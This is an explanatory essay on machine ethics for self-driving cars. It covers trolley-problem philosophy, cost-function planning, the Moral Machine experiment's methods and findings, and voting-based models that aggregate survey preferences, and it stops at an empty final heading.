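# Moral decisions in self-driving cars: machine ethics, the Moral Machine, and the case against treating morality as data

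## What a self-driving car decides, and why morality came into it

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving within its permitted conditions (certain streets, certain weather), with no human driver supervising. When a crash threatens, the car follows logic that engineers settled months or years earlier, whereas a human driver would improvise. Since the early 2010s, engineers, philosophers and psychologists have argued over whether that logic needs moral rules and, if so, who should write them. The debate draws on motion planning, a branch of robotics, and on a thought experiment about a runaway tram that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967 in a paper on abortion.

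### How the software picks a path

Most driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception programs turn the data into a map of the surroundings that might show lane edges, parked cars, a cyclist twenty metres ahead, and something at the kerb that is probably a pedestrian. A prediction program then estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds.

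Prediction matters because stopping takes time. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, by the Virginia transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014), reports that at 100 km/h a passenger car needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight, and that nobody can forecast traffic exactly over that span. A car that braked or swerved for every apparent threat would itself be a hazard, because its sensors can't always distinguish real threats from false ones. For example, a driver who approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turn lane at the last moment looks to the sensors just like a driver about to hit the queue.

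The motion planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, uses these predictions to compare candidate paths many times a second. In the simplest arrangement, it first discards every path that breaks a constraint, a condition that all paths must meet. For example, the tyres must be able to hold the curve, and the car must stay off the pavement. The planner then scores the remaining paths with a cost function and chooses the one with the lowest score. The cost function adds up whatever the engineers want less of, such as hard braking, lost time and closeness to other road users, each multiplied by a weight.

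When a cyclist is twenty metres ahead, the car can wait behind her, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the centre line to give her room, at some risk of meeting an oncoming car. The car will wait or pass wider if the engineers give more weight to keeping away from cyclists, and pass sooner and closer if they give more weight to avoiding lost time. These weights determine how much danger the cyclist faces, even if nobody on the team has mentioned ethics.

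A growing number of newer systems replace much of this with a neural network trained on recorded driving. The network takes in sensor data and produces a path, and training adjusts it until its paths come close to the ones human drivers took. An early example is Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle ALVINN, which learned to steer from two minutes of a human driver's example (Goodall, 2014, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*). No engineer writes down a weight for the cyclist's clearance in such a system. The network learns that trade-off from the recordings, and it is spread across the network's parameters, which complicates any proposal to set moral weights by hand. Many designs combine the two approaches by putting hand-written checks on what a network proposes.

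### The tram, the judge and the surgeon

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, used a runaway tram to test the claim that a person may sometimes knowingly bring about a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. Her question had nothing to do with automation. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of the tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

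She explained this by distinguishing negative duties, which require us not to injure people, from positive duties to aid them, which are generally weaker. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid five others, and the larger number saved is not enough on its own to justify that.

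Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, found a case that this explanation does not fit. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) first replaces the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not do it. She then changed the tram story so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to a switch. The passer-by can let five people die by doing nothing, or kill one by throwing the switch. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought that he may throw it.

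Thomson considered another explanation, that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his victim. His plan depends on the young man, whereas the passer-by could save his five even if the side track were empty. She then imagined a side track that loops back, so that only the one man's body stops the tram from coming round and hitting the five. The passer-by now needs his victim too, yet turning the tram still seemed permissible to her. Lillehammer reports in *The Trolley Problem*, the introduction to a volume of essays on the subject, that she later denied that the passer-by may throw the switch even in the original case.

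Lillehammer also points out that philosophers and the public use "the trolley problem" differently. For philosophers, it is usually the puzzle of why two cases with equal harms get different verdicts. In popular use, it is a single choice between five deaths and one. A crash dilemma, an imagined situation in which every option open to the car harms someone, usually keeps the single choice and leaves out the comparison that made philosophers doubt that counting deaths was enough.

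### From trams to cars

*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, asked how a machine could come to act morally. They distinguished top-down methods, in which programmers write a moral theory into the machine, from bottom-up methods, in which the machine learns from examples or rewards. They found limits in both and recommended combining them. Five years later, Goodall applied the question to cars and reported that he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash.

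His central example, which he adapted from Gary Marcus, puts a self-driving car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swings back into its lane (unlikely, since it has drifted so far) and otherwise ends in a severe crash with the bus. Goodall wrote down a simple formula for comparing such paths:

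$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of outcomes that one path might lead to, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The risk of the path is the sum of severity times probability over all its outcomes. Estimating the probabilities is technically hard, but the moral difficulty is in choosing the severities, as an example with invented numbers shows.

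| Path | Chance of a crash | Severity to the car's occupants | Risk, counting them alone | Risk, adding 40 points for injuries on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the bridge | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Head-on into the bus | 1.0 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 | 70 | 63 | 99 |

The car hits the bus if its calculation includes only its own occupants, but drives off the bridge if the bus passengers are included too. The physics and probabilities are the same in both cases. The outcome changes because a person made a different choice about who counts.

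Goodall shows that money is a poor measure of a crash's severity, even though it seems neutral. A car that minimised repair and medical bills would hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. He proposed starting with openly agreed rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and giving priority to protecting vulnerable road users. Later, a neural network would learn from people's ratings of crash scenarios while staying within those rules. In the final stage, the system would also have to produce explanations of its choices in ordinary language.

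In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin took the helmet case further. He argued that any program that prefers one kind of collision to another resembles a targeting algorithm, and that the people it targets have done nothing wrong; some of them bought the safer car or put on the helmet. He had drawn the same parallel with weapons in 2014, in a passage that Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes. Lin also argued that courts and neighbours forgive a driver who panics, but a programmer who writes a cost function a year before the crash has no such excuse. If the car is going to sacrifice its own passenger to save a busload of children, he thought, the passenger should at least be told beforehand.

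Jason Millar's tunnel problem (2014) focuses on that last worry. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child falls in the road at the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked both how the car should react and who should decide. He compared the choice to a decision about end-of-life care, which doctors do not make without consulting the patient, and argued that designers who silently make it themselves are being paternalistic. When the Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers of a robotics website about the case, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. Only 12% wanted the manufacturer or designer to decide, compared with 44% for the passenger and 33% for lawmakers. A poll of volunteers on one website is weak evidence about the general public, but it suggests that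 people can have a firm view about who should choose even when they disagree about the choice.

### Two moral theories and one crash

Most of the proposals since then draw on two families of moral theory, and one of Lin's cases shows the difference between them clearly. A person steering by hand is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control and swerves in the only direction it can, killing one pedestrian who would otherwise have been safe.

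Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would say the swerve was right because one death is better than five. The best-known version of this view is utilitarianism, which holds that people should maximise total welfare. In duty-based (or deontological) ethics, some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better overall result, and someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can reasonably object to the swerve. Lin adds that a manufacturer's lawyers might also object, because the driver would have caused the five deaths but the car caused the one.

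The case puts the software in the position of Thomson's passer-by. But a self-driving car that has been driving all along is more like Foot's tram driver, who injures someone on either track, and on Foot's account of duty it should then steer toward the one person. Duty-based ethics can therefore take numbers into account in some circumstances, and it is a mistake to treat it as the theory that tells the car to do nothing.

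Engineers will recognise both families, because consequentialism resembles a cost function and duties resemble constraints. Goodall describes duty-based ethics as a set of limits that a machine may not violate. He sees problems with both approaches. Software applies rules literally, so a rule against harming humans might forbid braking before a collision, because hard braking gives the occupants whiplash. Minimising total harm can still leave the same people bearing it repeatedly. He expects self-driving cars to need a combination of the two, and points to radiation protection. Sven Ove Hansson found that regulators in that field ask whether an exposure is justified, reduce overall exposure, and cap the dose that any one person may receive.

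### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act on moral considerations. The ethics of the people who build and use those machines is a separate subject, which includes questions such as whether a firm should test unfinished cars on public streets. Early programs in machine ethics only gave advice. Goodall describes one called Jeremy, which multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each pleasure or pain that its user typed in. A later program, MedEthEx, learned from expert judgments how to balance a doctor's duties.

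Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sets out the classification of ethical machines that most of the field uses. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a self-driving taxi that gets a blind passenger to work or one that blocks an ambulance. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety, like a car with automatic emergency braking. Explicit ethical agents represent moral considerations and reason with them. Such a car might represent the principles that people matter more than property and that people outside the car are owed special care, recognize when the two conflict in a situation its designers didn't foresee, and work out a defensible answer. Full ethical agents, such as human drivers, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

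Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought machine ethics should aim at explicit ethical agents, since full ones may never exist and implicit ones are not enough. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* argues against stopping at implicit agents for cars, because a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing when every path is likely to hurt someone. A real planner would still return whichever path scored lowest, or fall back on braking, but the outcome would depend on weights that nobody chose with such a case in mind.

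A planner is harder to classify as an implicit or explicit agent once someone has deliberately chosen its weights. A severity score for injuring a pedestrian is a moral consideration in numerical form, but an engineer did the reasoning behind it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between the two kinds of agent may sometimes be a matter of degree. He adds that a machine might make good moral decisions in some area, and people might still have good reason to keep those decisions for themselves.

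There are now four competing answers to the problem. One is to ask the public, as MIT researchers did from 2016 with the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors choose between two outcomes of a crash dilemma. Another is to set principles in advance, from moral theory or in an official code, and build cars that follow them. Some researchers would govern how cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary driving instead of focusing on dilemmas. Critics such as Maya Indira Ganesh argue that ethics is a human practice that no dataset or optimisation can replace.

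They disagree on four questions. Do cars face choices like the one at the tunnel? Do surveys about such choices measure what people think is right? If they do, what authority does a majority's preference have over everyone else on the road? Can anyone express moral considerations as a quantity for a motion planner to minimise?

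## Asking the public: the social dilemma study and the Moral Machine

The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan made the best-known case for asking the public. They began with a few small surveys in 2015 and launched the Moral Machine with a larger team the following year.

### The case for asking

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) conceded in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that crash dilemmas look unlikely. But they argued that even improbable events will happen with millions of self-driving cars on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them in any case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) added in *The Moral Machine experiment* that nobody knows how improbable the dilemmas are. Drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. They wrote that however rare these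 cases turn out to be, "we need to agree beforehand how they should be solved."

They used "we" to mean everyone who will share the road. Even if ethicists agreed on a rule, most citizens might find it repugnant. Those citizens could refuse to buy the cars or press to keep them off their streets, and then both the ethicists' work and the safety benefits would be lost. The researchers cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, so an unpopular rule about a handful of crashes might lead to far more deaths than any rule could prevent.

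One objection is that people who click on pictures at home would behave differently behind the wheel. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agree, but they don't want to copy a frightened driver's reflexes. Engineers can program a car, unlike a human driver, to do in an emergency what people think best when they have time to consider it. The team also agrees that policy experts should make the rules, rather than the public by referendum. Knowing what the public thinks can still help experts break a tie or prepare to explain a decision the public opposes. Another worry is that talk of killer cars frightens people, but the team found no evidence of this in its own surveys.

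This argument relies on the prediction that people will avoid cars whose rules they dislike, not on the majority being right about ethics. The surveys of 2015 were a first attempt to test that prediction.

### Six surveys and a social dilemma

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. *Science* published the results in 2016. Participants lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each. The surveys ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers discarded the responses of about a tenth of participants, who got it wrong. The analysis covers 1,928 people, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of the article.

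The first survey (182 people) described a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% of participants thought the sacrifice more moral. They then rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Fewer participants, 67%, expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise casualties. They expected real cars to count lives less than they should, which is the opposite of the science fiction fear of a machine that coldly adds up lives.

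Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. The second survey (451 people) varied that number from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number until it matched the first survey's 76%. So participants thought that several lives outweigh one, not that a passenger owes his life to any pedestrian in the car's way.

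The third survey (259 people) asked some participants to imagine a family member in the car beside them. This lowered their moral approval of cars that sacrifice passengers to minimise casualties, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Their willingness to buy such a car fell much further. Participants rated their likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers, even if ten or twenty pedestrians die, at a median of 50 out of 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties.

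The fourth survey (267 people) shows most clearly where the reluctance comes from. Participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, to rate how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed the passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for their likelihood of buying it. An algorithm that killed one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. Both algorithms sacrifice one life to save ten, so participants objected to being the person sacrificed rather than to the trade itself.

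Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer is safer still if their own car protects its passengers and all the others minimise casualties. Governments often make the cooperative choice compulsory in such situations, and the researchers give the example of laws that require parents to vaccinate children before they start school. The last two surveys tested whether people would accept a similar law for cars.

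Participants were generally reluctant to have the law require self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. In the fifth survey (376 people), they rated the sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law enforce it on algorithms than on people, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest for algorithms that saved ten lives, where the average had a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

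Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also do harm, because a law that put people off self-driving cars could delay their adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that self-driving cars would save 27,000 lives a year in some country once everyone used them, and that a rule requiring passenger sacrifice would save another 50. If the law delayed the changeover by one day, about 74 more people would die, and the rule would take about a year and a half to save that many. This argument against a mandate is stronger if crash dilemmas are rarer, because the rule would then save fewer lives.

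It depends on whether the drop from 59 to 21 would carry over to actual purchases. Participants were answering about a car none of them could buy, just after imagining their own death or a child's. The same people answered both questions, so the gap between the answers is better evidence than either number alone, but both answers are only stated intentions. The researchers cautioned that they were describing public feeling at the very start of a new issue, and that it was "not guaranteed to persist."

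### How the Moral Machine worked

The 2015 surveys varied only a few things, mainly how many people would die and who was in the car. A real crash could involve children, dogs, people crossing on a red light, and any mixture of these. Combining a dozen such factors produces millions of scenarios, and comparing countries multiplies the number of respondents needed. An ordinary survey of that size would have been too expensive, so the team built a website that people would visit for fun and share with their friends.

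The Moral Machine opened on 23 June 2016, at first in English and eventually in ten languages. By 20 December 2017, the last date covered by the analysis, about 2.3 million people had made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one, the car is carrying a man, a woman and a boy. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the three passengers. In every dilemma, everyone in the group that isn't spared dies. The visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes and has no third option, such as slowing the car down.

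The dilemmas come in sessions of 13. Twelve test six attributes twice each: species, number, age, fitness, social status and gender. The thirteenth is entirely random. In every dilemma, the program randomly varies three more attributes: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Excluding the entirely random ones, about 26 million different dilemmas are possible.

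At the end of a session, visitors see which character they spared most and how their priorities compare with everyone else's, and they can share this summary online. They can also fill in a survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed individual differences among 492,921 people who completed it.

The table lists the nine attributes from the largest effect to the smallest.

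| Attribute | Visitors tended to spare | Rather than | What the comparison involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets | Equal numbers on both sides |
| Number | More characters | Fewer | The same group with and without extra members |
| Age | The younger | The older | Children, adults and elderly people, matched by gender |
| Law | Legal crossers | People crossing on red | Pedestrians on both sides |
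| Social status | Executives | Homeless people | Doctors, criminals and pregnant women left out |
| Fitness | The fitter | The less fit | Athletes, ordinary adults and large adults |
| Gender | Women and girls | Men and boys | The same kinds of character on both sides |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians | Passengers | No crossing signals |
| Intervention | Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | Whoever is safe if it swerves | Every dilemma |

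### What an effect of 0.49 means

A visitor might save the family in the car because of the boy's age, because the pedestrians are crossing on red, or because she believes a car should protect its passengers. Researchers can't tell these reasons apart from one choice, but they can from thousands, because the program varies the attributes independently. Over many dilemmas, young characters are crossing legally, or riding in the car, as often as old ones.

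The researchers measured each attribute by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), a statistic that political scientists use to study how voters choose between candidates. It is the change in a group's probability of being spared when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. In simplified notation, for age:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{r}\big[P(\text{spared}\mid \text{younger}, r) - P(\text{spared}\mid \text{older}, r)\big]\,p(r)$$

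Here r is one combination of the remaining attributes, such as "pedestrians, crossing legally, safe if the car stays on course", and p(r) is its weight in the average.

For age, the AMCE is 0.49, which is the difference between the probability of sparing the younger group and the probability of sparing the older one. Visitors spared exactly one group in each age dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the higher one is (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices, not 49%, and the older group in about 25.5%. By the same calculation, the smallest effect, 0.06 for staying on course, is a split of 53% to 47%.

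The age dilemmas set children against adults, children against elderly people, or adults against elderly people. "Younger" can therefore mean adults as well as children, and 0.49 is an average over all three pairings.

An average can also hide how opinion divides. A figure of 74.5% would result if every visitor spared the young about three times out of four, or if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% tossed a coin. A legislator would probably want to know which of these was closer to the truth, but the AMCE alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

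The size of an effect also depends partly on the choices offered. In the age dilemmas, the two sides always differed in age. The team later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that including such dilemmas, and giving them equal weight, would halve the effects for species, age, social status, fitness and gender, and increase those for law, relation to the car and intervention. The order of the nine attributes therefore depends partly on the study's design.

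### What visitors chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues proposed them as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers have to consider. The preference for sparing the young clashes with a German government commission's 2017 code, which forbids distinctions by age. The researchers warned that a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain its decision and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child, though they did not say that Germany should change its position.

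They also compared individual characters, using the entirely random dilemmas in which one side had only one character. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. Visitors spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, but more likely to spare a criminal than a cat.

Visitors' personal characteristics had little effect on their preferences, and mattered less than where they lived. None of the six characteristics in the survey, which included age, income and political views, split visitors into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. The researchers considered these individual differences interesting in theory but not essential for policymakers.

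### Three clusters from 130 countries

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents each and calculated all nine AMCEs separately for every one. They then converted each AMCE to a standard score, which expresses how far a country lies above or below the average country on that attribute. Without this step, attributes on which countries vary widely would have dominated the comparison. The distance between countries A and B is then

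$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(z_{A,k}-z_{B,k})^2}$$

where z is a country's standard score on attribute k. Two countries are close if they depart from the average in the same ways.

A clustering program started with each country in its own group. It then repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups (Ward's method), until one group was left. The mergers formed a tree with three large branches near its root, which the researchers named Western, Eastern and Southern.

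The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin American countries, France and some territories once under French rule. The labels are approximate. When the researchers divided the same clustering tree into nine groups, France shared one with Algeria and Morocco, but also with Hungary, the Czech Republic and Mongolia.

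The clusters differ mainly in how strongly they hold preferences that most countries share. Eastern countries favoured the young much less than the others, and gave less weight to high status. Southern countries favoured both the young and people of high status much more. They also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Western countries had the strongest preference for letting the car stay on course. All three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

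Awad and colleagues compared the grouping with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses surveys of people's values to sort countries into cultural groups such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. When they divided the tree into nine clusters, the same number as the map's cultural groups, about 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. Language did not seem to explain the clusters, which stayed nearly the same when the team kept only the answers of visitors who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written description.

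These checks make it hard to dismiss the pattern as noise, but the position of a country with few respondents is less certain. If 101 people each complete one session, they make about 202 choices between younger and older groups. Even if those choices were independent, chance could shift the country's age effect by about 0.12 in either direction, which is large compared with the differences between many countries.

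### Individualism, law and inequality

Awad and colleagues also looked for features of a country that correlate with its respondents' preferences. The table gives their main results as rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rank the countries in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated.

| Country measure | Preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
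| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per person | Sparing legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

People in individualistic countries, where the culture stresses each person's distinct value, had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. The preference for saving the young was weaker in collectivistic countries, where the culture stresses respect for elders. The researchers thought this difference could be a serious obstacle to any universal code, since number and age are arguably the preferences policymakers most need to consider.

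Rule of law is a World Bank measure of how much people trust and obey a country's legal institutions. Visitors from countries where it is weak were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed on red, presumably because they see rules broken more often and punished less. The effect is modest, since a rise of one standard deviation in rule of law goes with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally.

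In countries with a wide gap between rich and poor, visitors favored executives over homeless people more strongly. One possible explanation is that living with inequality makes people more willing to accept it in a crash. But Awad and colleagues point out that high-status people are over-represented among the respondents, particularly in unequal countries, so some of the correlation may reflect well-off visitors sparing people like themselves. The researchers worried about this because high-status people are also likely to be early buyers of self-driving cars, and cars that followed their preferences would protect these wealthy owners at other people's expense.

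"The Moral Machine experiment" does not claim to have found the causes of any of these patterns. It uses the correlations only as evidence that the answers mean something. If visitors had been clicking at random, or merely enjoying the spectacle, there would be no reason for a country's results to vary with its courts or its distribution of income. That is a fair inference about the data as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the visitors from any one country represent its population.

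### How far the researchers trust their own data

The Moral Machine's participants were people who had heard of the website and chose to visit it, rather than a random sample. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring only if visitors think like non-visitors in the same demographic group, which the researchers call a strong assumption. They did not reweight the answers from the other 129 countries.

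A worldwide average also requires deciding how much each country counts. The published figures include every decision, so countries with many participants, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, have the most influence. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as China, and weighting them by population would let a few very large countries determine much of the result. The researchers describe all three options as justifiable and open to criticism.

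The dilemmas also tell visitors for certain who will die and whether the figure on the crossing is a child, information that no car has with certainty. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also never asked visitors to imagine their own spouse or child among the characters. They say their earlier work had found no strong effect of such ties on moral preferences. In that work, moral approval fell only somewhat when a relative was in the car, but having a relative in the car strongly affected willingness to buy.

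"The Moral Machine Experiment" is mostly cautious about what governments should do with its results. It says that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies want, and that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. A footnote in the supplement adds that the researchers do not endorse valuing any humans above others, and do not suggest that cars should discriminate by any of the categories on the site. On this reading, a regulator can use the Moral Machine like an opinion poll, to learn where to expect resistance.

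"The Moral Machine Experiment" ends more ambitiously, describing machine ethics as a chance for people to decide together what is right and wrong, and then to ensure that machines, "unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences." A regulator can consult a poll and then set it aside, but a car that unerringly follows public preferences needs a procedure for turning millions of conflicting answers into one decision.

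## Turning survey answers into a decision rule

While the Moral Machine was still collecting answers, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a procedure of this kind in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* and built it on the website's data. Three of the seven had also worked on the Moral Machine. They note that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that a programmer could copy into a car, and they propose using society's opinion as an approximation. They cite Conitzer and colleagues, who suggested that pooling many people's moral views might give better decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. That is plausible for mistakes in different directions, but pooling does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

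### A vote in four steps

In the first step, people compare pairs of outcomes. The program stores each outcome as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested a few dozen comparisons per person, but their Moral Machine data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each, or roughly one session on the website.

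The second step fits a preference model to each person, meaning a statistical model that predicts which of two outcomes that person would choose. The researchers use the Thurstone–Mosteller model. It gives every outcome an average score, which here is a weighted sum of the outcome's features, and assumes that a person's actual score varies randomly around that average. The probability that someone prefers outcome a to outcome b is then

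$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi(w \cdot a - w \cdot b)$$

where w is the person's list of weights and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two average scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 84%, and a lead of two points 98%.

The third step combines the individual models into one that approximates everybody's preferences, so that the car does not have to run 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash. When the models are weighted sums, the simplest way to combine them is to average their weights.

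The fourth step happens on the road, when the car faces a few options. The summary model gives a probability for each possible ranking of them. The researchers treat a probability of 30% as if 30% of voters held that ranking, then apply a voting rule. They reserve this step for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

They tested the learning and summarising steps on synthetic data, for which they knew the true preferences, and report that the results support the accuracy of both. They also ran the whole system on the Moral Machine data. Accuracy in this kind of work means agreement with the input preferences, so a system could reproduce its respondents' choices perfectly and still make a morally wrong choice.

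### What the theorems guarantee

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Plurality counts first-place votes. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. An engineer would seem to need a reason to prefer one.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with their summary model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet these conditions, so the engineer doesn't have to choose among them.

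The proof compares rankings in pairs. If option a has a higher average score than option b, then under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, any ranking that places a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. So b has no advantage over a in any pair, and a rule that treats options alike cannot elect b while rejecting a. The car therefore doesn't need to hold an election. It calculates one score per option and takes the highest, much as a motion planner picks the best-scoring path.

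A second theorem concerns consistency when the list of options changes. Suppose half the voters rank five paths in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, x wins with an average of 3 points to y's 2.5. If u and v turn out to be blocked, and every voter still ranks the other three in the same order, y wins by 1.5 to 1, so the car would switch from x to y because two paths it was not going to take had closed. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when the votes come from a Thurstone–Mosteller model and the rule is Borda or Copeland.

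Both results take the summary model as given. They guarantee that the vote is faithful to that model, but they don't guarantee that it accurately represents the people surveyed.

### Guessing a person's weights from thirteen answers

Fourteen answers give very little information about someone's moral outlook. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with data from the same website. It first reduces the site's characters and circumstances to 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor, so a female doctor counts towards two of them. A respondent's weights on the features give a score for each outcome, and the difference between two scores gives the probability of choosing to swerve. Even then, the model has 18 weights to estimate from the 13 choices in a session.

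Their solution is to assume that people in a group resemble one another. Each respondent's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the group's weights:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w_i$ is one person's list of weights and $w^g$ is the group's, which Kim and colleagues call its norms. $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members' weights vary for each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who give extra weight to babies usually also give extra weight to pregnant women, a respondent's answers about babies help predict how she would treat a pregnant woman. The researchers illustrated the method with 99 Danish respondents, estimating Danish norms and each person's weights.

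Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on data from 10,000 respondents, who had made 13 decisions each. They fitted it to the first eight decisions of a sample of respondents and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with two simpler models that gave everyone the same weights and a third that estimated each person separately. The hierarchical model's predictions improved steadily as the sample grew from 4 people to 128. The model that estimated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's decisions to predict another's. They show the accuracies only on a graph and do not state them as percentages.

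They also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People were slower on the dilemmas where the model gave each option a probability close to 50%. The researchers had not used the response times to fit the model, so this is decent evidence that it captures something about which choices people find hard.

However, when someone with unusual views has given few answers, the model fills the gaps with the group's norms, so its estimate of her views tends to be too close to the average. Kim and colleagues did not try to turn the weights into a single decision, and pointed to the voting-based system as a natural complement.

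### Three voters, two winners

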